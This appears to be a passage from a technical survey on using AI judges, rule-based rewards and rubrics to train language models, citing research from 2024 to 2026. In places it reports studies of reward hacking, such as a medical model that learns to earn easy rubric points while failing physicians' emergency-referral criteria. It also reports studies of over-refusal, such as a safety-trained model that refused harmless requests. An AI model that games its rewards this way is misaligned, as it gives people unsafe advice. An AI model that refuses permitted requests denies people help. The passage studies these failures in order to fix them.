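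*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a detailed policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy assigns each request one of three kinds of response. A request for malware should get a brief apology and a plain refusal. Someone who mentions wanting to die should get an empathetic reply that gives no method of suicide. A request to summarise a news report about a crime should get a full answer.

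The researchers broke the policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, or that it criticises the user's morals. In their experience, language models were more accurate on narrow questions like these than when rating a response against a whole policy.

A grader model answers each question with "yes" or "no", and a program turns the probabilities of those two words into a number $\phi_i$. The program also combines these numbers into probabilities for five broader classes, from an ideal response to one with forbidden content. Depending on the kind of response required, this produces between 18 and 23 numbers, and the reward is

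$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the score of an ordinary preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, and $w_i$ is the weight of each number.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones (judgmental or illogical, for instance) and one that did what the user asked. The policy already determines their order, so nobody had to rank them. For each pair in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, fitting minimises

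$$\max\big(0,\;1-R(x,y_a)+R(x,y_b)\big)$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point.

Suppose a preference model that scores only helpfulness gives a working piece of malware 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. The rules have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5 to put it at least 1 point ahead. If the grader assigns a probability of 0.95 that the malware response complies and 0.05 that the refusal does, a weight of −3 on that proposition is enough, bringing the totals to −0.85 and 0.35. The weights depend on the preference model, and a developer who replaces that model can fit new weights on a laptop in a few minutes.

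The researchers tuned the grader's instructions using only 518 human-labelled responses. On this set, the largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, got 94% of the propositions right, and the smallest got 44%, worse than guessing. The researchers chose a grader without safety training because a model trained only to be helpful identified forbidden content more precisely.

The researchers compared a model trained this way with one trained only for helpfulness and one trained on additional human safety labels. For the first two columns of results, team members rated responses without knowing which model wrote them. For the last column, a grader checked responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

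| Training | No forbidden content, human ratings | Harmless requests not refused, human ratings | No forbidden content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues summarised the human ratings with the F1 score, a kind of average that falls when either number is low. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards scored 97.1, the one trained on human safety labels scored 91.7, and the one with no safety training scored 95.8. By this measure, human labels made the model worse and the rules helped only a little. This is probably because 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless, and a model rarely produces forbidden content when nobody asks for it. The WildChat results show the value of the rules much more clearly. The grader there used the same propositions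 as the training reward, but the improvement was also large on two other automated checks.

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about one in seven harmless requests. A first version had refused every harmless request in the test, because its preference model had seen too few examples of labellers marking down needless refusals and so scored refusals almost as highly as good answers. The researchers added such examples to the data and trained again. A rule that penalises refusing harmless requests doesn't depend on how many such examples the dataset contains.

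Much of the safety improvement came from using the rules as a reward in reinforcement learning. The researchers had also trained their model to imitate the ideal responses from the weight-fitting data, but when they kept this step and dropped the rules from reinforcement learning, safety improved only moderately. Scores on four general capability tests were about the same with or without the rules.

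### A judge that reads the policy

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described how the company had trained o1, its first family of reasoning models, to follow its safety policies. The method teaches the model the text of the policies, whereas *Constitutional AI* used its principles only to produce training data.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only for helpfulness. It puts the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt and has the model reason about it before answering. A judge that is also given the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then removes the policy from the prompts of the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In one example, a user asks in a simple cipher how a pornography site can take payments that the police can't trace. The trained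 model decodes the request, reasons about the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

Reinforcement learning follows, in which the same judge rewards responses that comply with the policy. People write the policy but don't label any responses or reasoning for this training.

Mu and colleagues had split their policy into propositions because models judged those more accurately. Here the judge works from the policy text itself. Stronger judges may have made the splitting less necessary. OpenAI also selected policy text for each request's category, so the model had less to read at once.

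OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without extended reasoning, in its o1 system card. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o1 responded safely 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, o1 answered 94%, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. The largest change was on prompts with images, where o1 answered 96% of the harmless requests and GPT-4o answered only 48%, although the share of safe responses fell from 99% with GPT-4o to 96% with o1.

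These figures are weak evidence about the judge because o1 also differs from GPT-4o in its reasoning and much of its other training. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the judge's reward from that of imitating policy-based answers. An automated grader produced the scores, so models assessed answers in both training and evaluation.

### Who borrowed from whom

Researchers working on general quality took AI labeling from safety research, where it had been used to train for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues credit *Constitutional AI* with introducing RLAIF, and Cui and colleagues cite both that paper and Lee and colleagues' as the approach they want to extend.

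Another forerunner of OpenAI's itemised rules is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot described in September 2022, three months before *Constitutional AI*. Mu and colleagues liken OpenAI's rules to Sparrow's. Sparrow's developers trained a reward model to detect violations of separate rules, but people supplied the labels, in more than 14,000 conversations. *Deliberative alignment* shares four authors with *Rule Based Rewards*, and a fifth was lead author of the Sparrow paper. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* calls the method a straightforward extension of existing technology.

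There is less sign of borrowing in the other direction. Mu and colleagues do not cite *UltraFeedback*, though that doesn't rule out influence. They cite the 2023 preprint of *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, but as an example of the approach they wanted to avoid, training a reward model on AI comparisons. Mu's and Lee's groups both ended up using a judge's output directly as a reward. Neither was the first to get rewards from a language model, since Lee and colleagues cite several attempts from 2022 and 2023.

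*Rule Based Rewards* combined a list of criteria, a grader's verdict on each and a weighted sum, which are the main parts of later rubric training. *Rubrics as Rewards* applied the same combination to medicine and science in 2025. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* classifies OpenAI's propositions as an early "atomic" rubric, meaning one used to judge whether a response meets a criterion rather than how well. But it describes work on evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety as converging independently on explicit criteria.

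Direct borrowing from OpenAI is possible given the dates, but unproven. Rubrics come from educational assessment, and adding up weighted marks is obvious enough that several groups could have thought of it independently. Mu and colleagues did see a use for their rules outside safety. They thought essays would be hard to reduce to rules, but suggested that a rule could penalise slang while a preference model trained on human labels judged the essay's coherence.

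## Generative reward models: how a written verdict becomes a reward

The judge in Lee and colleagues' direct-RLAIF and the grader in OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards* were language models that followed written instructions. Developers have since trained models specifically to judge. These models still produce text, but reinforcement learning needs a number, so a program has to extract one. It can read the probability of a particular word, copy a score the judge wrote, or record which of two responses the judge chose.

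### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, fine-tuned language models to check solutions to maths problems. The model reads a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and learns to continue with the right word. The reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes":

$$r(x,y)=P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution and $I$ the question. Like the soft labels in *Constitutional AI*, the probability preserves the model's uncertainty. The older kind of verifier computes its score through a separate output, as a scalar reward model does, and does not use the model's ability to write.

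In a second version, the model first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, $v$, and then answers the question. Any single check may contain a mistake of its own, so the researchers sampled $K=32$ checks and averaged the probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_k,I)$$

Averaging also helps with a problem seen in *Constitutional AI*, where written reasoning pushed nearly every label towards 0 or 1. If 24 of 32 checks end in a near-certain "Yes" and the other eight in a near-certain "No", the average score is about 0.75.

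In one test problem, a man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month and two other services that cost $10 each, less 20% for buying them together. The proposed solution includes the cost of only one of those two services, which gives savings of $42 instead of the correct $34. The older verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the verifier that wrote out its checks scored it 0.0015.

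Zhang and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of several solutions, not to train a policy. When their verifier chose among solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Verifiers trained on grade-school problems also raised the share of competition problems solved, from 28% to 44.6%.

A judge's task is easier if it has a reference answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses such a judge, called a verifier, for reinforcement learning in a range of subjects, with the verifier's confidence as the reward. The verifier only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. It could accept "heart attack" where the reference has "myocardial infarction", which a program that compares strings would mark wrong.

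### One response or two

Essays and advice have no single correct answer, so a judge usually writes a score or compares responses. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, while a pairwise judge chooses the better of two. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds at Meta on the same data. Both reasoned in writing first, and the pointwise judge then gave a score between 0 and 10.

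The researchers tested the judges on pairs of answers to exam, maths, coding and instruction-following questions. A fixed check had established which answer in each pair was right. They showed each pair to the pairwise judge in both orders.

| Judge | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes with the order, or scores tie |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8 billion parameters | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, 8 billion, rewarded only when correct in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% |
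| Pointwise, 8 billion | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| Pairwise, 70 billion | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| Pointwise, 70 billion | 65.0% | 13.7% |

A pointwise judge is given one response at a time, so order cannot affect it, and the middle column gives its accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judging does better by this stricter standard.

This standard favours the pointwise judge, though, because a pairwise judge that picks at random in each order has a 25% chance of being right in both, while a pointwise judge that assigns random scores has about a 50% chance of ranking the pair correctly. In a single order, the small pairwise judge was right about 59% of the time. The small pointwise judge would be right 58.5% of the time if its ties were broken at random, so the two are about equally accurate.

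They differ mainly in what happens when the judge can't tell the responses apart. Two tied responses get the same advantage in GRPO, so training doesn't favour either one. A verdict that depends on the order in which the judge sees the responses makes training favour one of them for no good reason.

Pairwise judging also takes more compute in reinforcement learning. With 16 responses to a prompt, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, a pointwise judge runs 16 times. Those responses form 120 pairs, so a pairwise judge that compares every pair in both orders runs 240 times. The pointwise judges in *J1* wrote 300 to 400 tokens per judgment, and most of the pairwise ones wrote about 500. At those lengths, judging one prompt's responses would take roughly 5,600 tokens pointwise or 120,000 pairwise. A developer can compare fewer pairs, but the ranking is then less certain.

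A judge can also read several responses together and write a score for each. Whitehouse and colleagues tried this with pairs, and the scores were further apart than the pointwise judge's, presumably because differences are easier to see side by side.

### Whether reasoning helps

Unlike a scalar reward model, a judge that reasons has to generate hundreds of tokens before its verdict. Evidence is mixed on whether the reasoning makes the judge more accurate.

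On the questions with known answers, the 70-billion-parameter judge from *J1* was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a scalar model from DeepSeek-AI. On a set of human preferences, the scalar model scored 68.3% and the judge 66.3%. But the judge started from a larger model, which already scored 65.7% on the first test before any training as a judge.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison. They built that scalar model and a generative one, DeepSeek-GRM, from the same 27-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma 2, with training data as similar as the two methods allowed. The generative model scored higher on two benchmarks, by 4 and 11 points, and the scalar model scored higher on the other two, by 4 points on human preferences and 7 on questions with known answers. Across all four, the generative model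 averaged 69.9% and the scalar model 68.6%.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at great length, on 300 comparisons, and it did worse than a smaller judge they had trained on examples of short critiques.

But reasoning does make it useful to run the same judge more than once on a response. A generative judge can produce a different argument each time, and a developer can combine the results, whereas a scalar model always gives the same response the same score.

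### Training the judge

*J1* trains the judge itself with reinforcement learning. The judge reads two responses, reasons about them and gives a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches a known preference and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning that led to correct verdicts. This makes judging open-ended answers a task with a verifiable reward, as long as the better response is already known.

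The researchers obtained 22,000 such pairs without human labels. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For 17,000 prompts from real conversations, a model altered the user's request and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse response. If the user had asked for a vegetarian dinner, the worse response might suggest chicken.

A pointwise judge can learn from the same pairs, even though the correct score for each response is unknown. It scores the two responses separately, and both judgments receive a reward if the better response gets the higher score.

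Training raised the larger judge's accuracy on questions with known answers from 65.7% to 72.9%, but its agreement with human preferences only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The labels probably explain the difference, because the judge learned from them to find wrong answers and missed instructions, and people often like or dislike a response for other reasons. Another judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same pairs with Direct Preference Optimization and reached 70.2% on the questions with known answers, so reinforcement learning accounts for some, but not most, of the improvement.

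Other groups trained similar judges at about the same time. RM-R1 and Think-J also learned to reason through reinforcement learning on known preferences.

### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM reads a prompt and any number of responses. It writes principles that suit the case, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. These principles are much like a rubric because the model writes new ones each time, whereas a constitution is written once for all prompts.

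Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% when the researchers kept only the principles that had led it to the right verdict. For Gemma 2, the three figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. The last figure in each case is inflated because the researchers needed the correct answers to select the principles, but it indicates how much a judge might gain from learning to write better ones.

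Training has two stages. In the first, a model judges each set of responses several times. The researchers discard the judgments that pick the wrong response, along with any set that the model always judges correctly, and fine-tune the model on the rest. For difficult cases, they also tell the model which response is best before asking it to judge. This produces more correct verdicts, but the model sometimes cuts its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks.

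The second stage is GRPO. A judgment earns 1 if the best response receives the highest score and −1 otherwise. Removing the principles lowered average accuracy from 69.9% to 67.5%.

For a more reliable reward, the judge runs $k$ times with the responses in shuffled order, and a program adds up the scores:

$$S_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the score of response $i$ in run $j$. If one reply gets 7, 6 and 8 and another gets 7, 7 and 5, the totals are 21 and 19, although the first run could not separate them. Totals also form a finer scale, from 32 to 320 for 32 runs.

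Some runs produce poor principles or critiques, so the researchers trained a second, scalar model to predict whether a judgment is correct. They then added up the scores from only the half of the runs that this model rated highest.

### Why extra votes add so little

Combining several judgments should help a great deal if their errors are independent. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and five votes decide by majority. The majority is right whenever at least three votes are, which has a probability of

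$$\sum_{m=3}^{5}\binom{5}{m}\,0.7^{m}\,0.3^{5-m}\approx 0.84$$

Now suppose the judge has a bias that makes it wrong every time on 20% of comparisons, perhaps because it prefers the longer answer. If its overall accuracy is 70%, it must be right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Five votes then raise overall accuracy only to about 79%, and no number of votes can raise it above 80%, because voting only removes mistakes that vary from one run to the next.

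The measured gains suggest that most errors recur across samples. A single sampled judgment from DeepSeek-GRM was right 67.9% of the time on average. Adding up eight judgments raised accuracy to 70.6%, adding up 32 raised it to 71.0%, and filtering the 32 with the second model raised it to 72.8%. If the errors were independent, 32 votes would have raised accuracy well above 90%. A single judgment with sampling randomness switched off scored 69.9%, only 1.1 points below 32 unfiltered judgments.

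Whitehouse and colleagues also used 32 votes. Their smaller judge's accuracy on maths pairs rose from 70.0% to 76.6%, but its agreement with human preferences rose only from 60.3% to 60.6%. This may be because voting can correct a calculation slip that occurs in only some runs, whereas a mismatch between the judge's preferences and people's will probably recur in every run.

Voting may still be cheaper than using a larger judge. On RewardBench, a widely used set of about 3,000 comparisons, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM were about as accurate as one judgment from a 671-billion-parameter model trained the same way.

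### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy as the share of pairs in which it picks the response already labelled as better. This accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are used. Liu and colleagues list a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, that scored 94.1% on RewardBench but predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models, only 56.6% of the time. The larger judge from *J1* scored 93.3% and 66.3% on the same two tests. Its developers had used RewardBench to decide which version of the judge to keep, so its 93.3% is somewhat inflated.

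A correct verdict can also come with a bad argument. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picks the better answer but writes that both are accurate and that this one is better organised, while the human reviewer objected to historical errors in the other answer.

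The researchers compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. When a judge's verdict was correct, its critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On maths problems, by contrast, models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

The difference comes from the number of possible answers. A maths problem has so many possible answers that a wrong argument seldom reaches the right one, but a comparison has only two. A judge that can assess 60% of pairs and guesses on the other 40% will be right about 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. If the judge is trained with reinforcement learning, those correct guesses earn the same reward as sound judgments.

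The exact percentages are uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro measured how closely the critiques matched human explanations, and the researchers validated this method on only 49 examples. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Judging the Justification* that an argument can differ from the human explanation and still be valid, so some of the critiques counted as flawed may have been sound.

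Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasoning worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a judge that writes criteria, decides which response is better on each, and then gives an overall verdict. Reinforcement learning on the overall verdict raised the verdict's accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%. But accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, because the judge had learned to choose a winner and make its decisions on the criteria match.

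To prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained another model to compare two responses on a single criterion, without access to the other criteria or the judge's overall verdict. The judge earns an extra reward each time its decision on a criterion matches this model's. Together with guidance from well-written criteria during training, this raised accuracy on individual criteria to 65.8% and overall accuracy to 76.7%.

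Wang and colleagues instead reward a judge for making the main points that a human reviewer made. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also train a model to predict this reward for comparisons without a human critique.

Sun and colleagues don't use human explanations. They score an argument on whether its claims are well supported, whether it covers the important differences between the responses, and whether the verdict follows from it. They then train the judge to prefer the better of two arguments for the same correct verdict. Better arguments seem to produce somewhat better verdicts. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 73.5% to 76.2% on a test where the responses differed subtly. On a set of hard comparisons where the judge had to be right with the responses in both orders, accuracy rose from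 48.3% to 52.0%.

### Accurate judges and useful rewards

A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. Chen and colleagues used several reward models to choose training examples for the same chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On two judge benchmarks, ArmoRM, a scalar model, averaged 79.1%, and RubricRM, which writes explicit criteria, averaged 76.3%. But the chat model averaged a win rate of 47.1% on two chat tests after training with RubricRM, compared with 42.2% after training with ArmoRM and 40.3% before training.

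Benchmark accuracy is still somewhat relevant, since the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter judge had the highest benchmark average and also produced the best chat model. But the chat tests also rely on model judges, which may favour some of the same qualities as the reward models.

This experiment used Direct Preference Optimization, in which a reward model labels a fixed set of responses. Judging is harder in reinforcement learning because the responses change as the policy learns. A judge that favors longer answers may do well on a benchmark where those answers happen to be better, and then reward a policy for padding. Sun and colleagues cite RationaleRM, another 2026 study, for the finding that reward models with high benchmark accuracy can perform poorly when used for reinforcement learning.

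### Judging research proposals

Judging is hardest where experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

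At first, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and rated the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. A stricter estimate, using only researchers who had rated both proposals, is 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

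The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. All the other leading models were close to chance, with the lowest at about 41%. These pairs are relatively clear cases, so the models would probably do no better on the many proposals that divided the researchers. With only 92 pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the models are hard to rank.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Scoring each proposal separately gave nearly the same result at the highest setting, 58%. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

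The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, even though the instructions told both them and the researchers not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. A reward from such a judge could train a model to write proposals that match the request closely, whether or not the research is worth doing.

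A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used at most a few thousand tokens and could not search the web. The objection is fair if the labels are treated as the truth about which research is better, but it matters less if the aim is to predict what researchers will prefer after a quick reading.

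Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers. Fable 5 was already right 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

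## Rubrics: writing criteria and turning verdicts into a number

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards used one fixed set of yes-or-no propositions. That is enough for refusals, because good refusals resemble one another, but each question about medicine or chemistry needs its own criteria. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared in 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions.

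### A rubric for each question

The model that writes the rubric receives the question and a reference answer. It is told to write 7 to 20 criteria that a judge can check without outside knowledge. It labels each one essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake).

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate doctors should give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric's two essential criteria are applying the formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three criteria labeled important cover the reason for a partial dose, the calculation steps and the use of the patient's data. An optional criterion covers the meaning of a blood value, and the pitfall is failing to mention the risk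 of overcorrection.

The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so the models usually wrote close to the minimum. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, wrote the science rubrics.

During training, a judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a program computes the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. A response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. Other rubrics subtract points for mistakes, so *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) divides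 by the positive weights only.

If a rubric has a single criterion and a program can check it, the formula reduces to a verifiable reward. A rubric can also combine criteria checked by a program with criteria graded by a judge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* to train a model at Huawei to answer questions about images. When a criterion has an exact target, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. The language model isn't given the target, so it can't copy it by mistake. A judge grades the remaining criteria.

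Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and having it give one score from 1 to 10. They call this implicit aggregation and call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation requires no numerical weights, and the judge can give a low score to an otherwise good answer that has one serious failure. But the score doesn't show which criteria the response met.

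The single score worked better overall. It improved results by a relative 31% at most on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with a judge that had no rubric. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as being correct and concise, worked less well because they missed each question's specific requirements.

Rubrics helped most when the judge was small. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it scored 27.9% and 25.3%. But the benefit didn't shrink steadily as judges got larger, since rubrics added almost nothing with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

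### Two very different replies with the same score

Consider again the parent whose two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. Suppose the rubric has one criterion of each kind:

- Essential (1.0): tells the parent to see a doctor at once.
- Important (0.7): explains why a fever is serious at this age.
- Optional (0.3): describes how to keep the baby comfortable.
- Pitfall (0.9): avoids suggesting that the parent wait for the fever to pass.

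The weights add up to 2.9. Reply A tells the parent to see a doctor and avoids the pitfall but meets no other criterion, so it scores 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9. Reply B is informative and avoids the pitfall but never mentions a doctor, so it scores 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.9. Reply C meets all four criteria and scores 2.9. Reply D only avoids the pitfall and scores 0.9.

| Reply | Weighted sum | Advantage in GRPO | Sum with a required criterion | Advantage in GRPO |
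|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all but important and optional | 0.655 | 0 | 0.655 | 0.56 |
| B: all but essential | 0.655 | 0 | 0 | −0.96 |
| C: everything | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.36 |
| D: pitfall only | 0.310 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.96 |

The mean of the four weighted sums is 0.655, so A and B both have an advantage of zero. Training makes C more probable and D less probable, but the scores don't favour A over B, even though only A tells the parent what to do.

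The last two columns show the results when the essential criterion is required. A program multiplies the sum by 1 if the reply meets that criterion and by 0 if it doesn't. A now has a positive advantage and B a negative one. However, B and D now get the same score, although B is more informative. If none of the four replies mentioned a doctor, they would all score zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to training.

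Yu and colleagues use a somewhat more lenient rule that allows partial credit on a criterion. The reward drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below one half or if two or more earn only partial credit. Across 15 benchmarks, models trained with their full method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than models trained on verifiable rewards alone, but the method includes several other changes, so the rule may account for little of the gain. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the score in the same way to enforce criteria written to prevent reward hacking.

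### Easy points

A policy trained on a weighted sum can learn to write replies like B. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts with this kind of reward. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. HealthBench also has criteria that physicians agreed on for recurring situations, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept these out of training, and the model's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model produced about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation.

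A weighted sum doesn't adjust the credit for a criterion according to how hard it is to meet. Reminding a patient to drink water, for example, is much easier than deciding whether they need an ambulance. Edits to the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases revealed the problem before any training. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

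One remedy is to put related criteria in a group and give credit only if the response meets all of them. If $q_i$ is 1 when the response complies with criterion $i$, the score of group $I_k$ is

$$s_k=\prod_{i\in I_k} q_i$$

and the group carries the combined weight of its criteria. Take three equally weighted criteria that together make up half of a rubric. In an ordinary sum, meeting one of them always adds about 0.17 to the reward. In a group, it adds 0.5 if the response also meets the other two, and nothing otherwise. If the policy meets the other two 20% of the time, an easy criterion is worth only 0.1 on average.

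Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single score works better than a sum. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so their length was not the main cause of the loss.

The researchers' full method sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives each group a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. With this method, the trained model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, better than 26.0 but far below its score of 54.1 before training. The choice of formula therefore explains only part of the damage. A language model rather than a physician judged whether the answers met the criteria, but two other comparisons without a rubric also favoured the original model's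 medical answers.

Some criteria make sense only if the response has met another. For example, a response shouldn't earn much credit for explaining its diagnosis clearly if the diagnosis is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes mapping these dependencies for each prompt and adjusting the individual scores before adding them up.

According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), replacing each yes or no with the judge's probability of "yes" changes the result little, because confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The linear sum remained the default in November 2026.

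### What physicians contributed

HealthBench can be used to compare rubrics written by people with rubrics written by models. It includes physicians' criteria and, for 4,203 of its conversations, an ideal answer vetted by clinicians. Gunjal and colleagues again trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this time on about 3,500 of the conversations, and tested it on 1,000 others. In every version with a rubric, the judge read all the criteria together and gave one score.

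| What the judge used during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Human knowledge clearly helped, but physicians did not have to write the criteria. A model could extract criteria from an answer, and the resulting reward was about as useful as one based on the physicians' rubric. The physicians' rubric even had an advantage in this test, because HealthBench grades results with the same kind of rubric.

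Small differences in the table mean little. Apparently the same setup, with o3-mini writing rubrics from reference answers, scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another. That difference of 1.3 points is larger than the 1.1-point gap between the model's rubrics and the physicians', so the gap is no evidence that the model's are better. The weakest rubric method beat scoring against a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues call the improvement significant.

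A model that writes better rubrics can replace some of the human input. Without reference answers, rubrics by o3-mini led to a score of 32.4% and rubrics by GPT-4o to 34.2%. The GPT-4o result is about halfway between o3-mini's score and the result with reference answers, and it is close to the result with physicians' rubrics. Six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, and even the lowest resulting score was 31.1%.

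The physicians' answers were much less useful as text to imitate. Fine-tuning the model on them led to a score of 20.4%, lower than with any of the judge-based rewards. One possible reason is the quality of the answers. Tkachenko and colleagues found that they do not score highly on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, and decided to treat them as examples rather than ideal answers. A rubric writer can still use an imperfect answer to identify which facts matter.

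The reference answers for the 40,000 questions in the main experiments came from existing datasets. Gunjal and colleagues say that reference answers are written by experts or stronger language models, so a rubric based on a reference answer may not contain human knowledge.

The weights seem to have mattered little. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. These results come from the version in which the judge gives a single score, and there it can often infer that a correct dose matters more than a tidy explanation. They don't show that weights are unimportant when verdicts on separate criteria are added up.

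### Checklists from instructions

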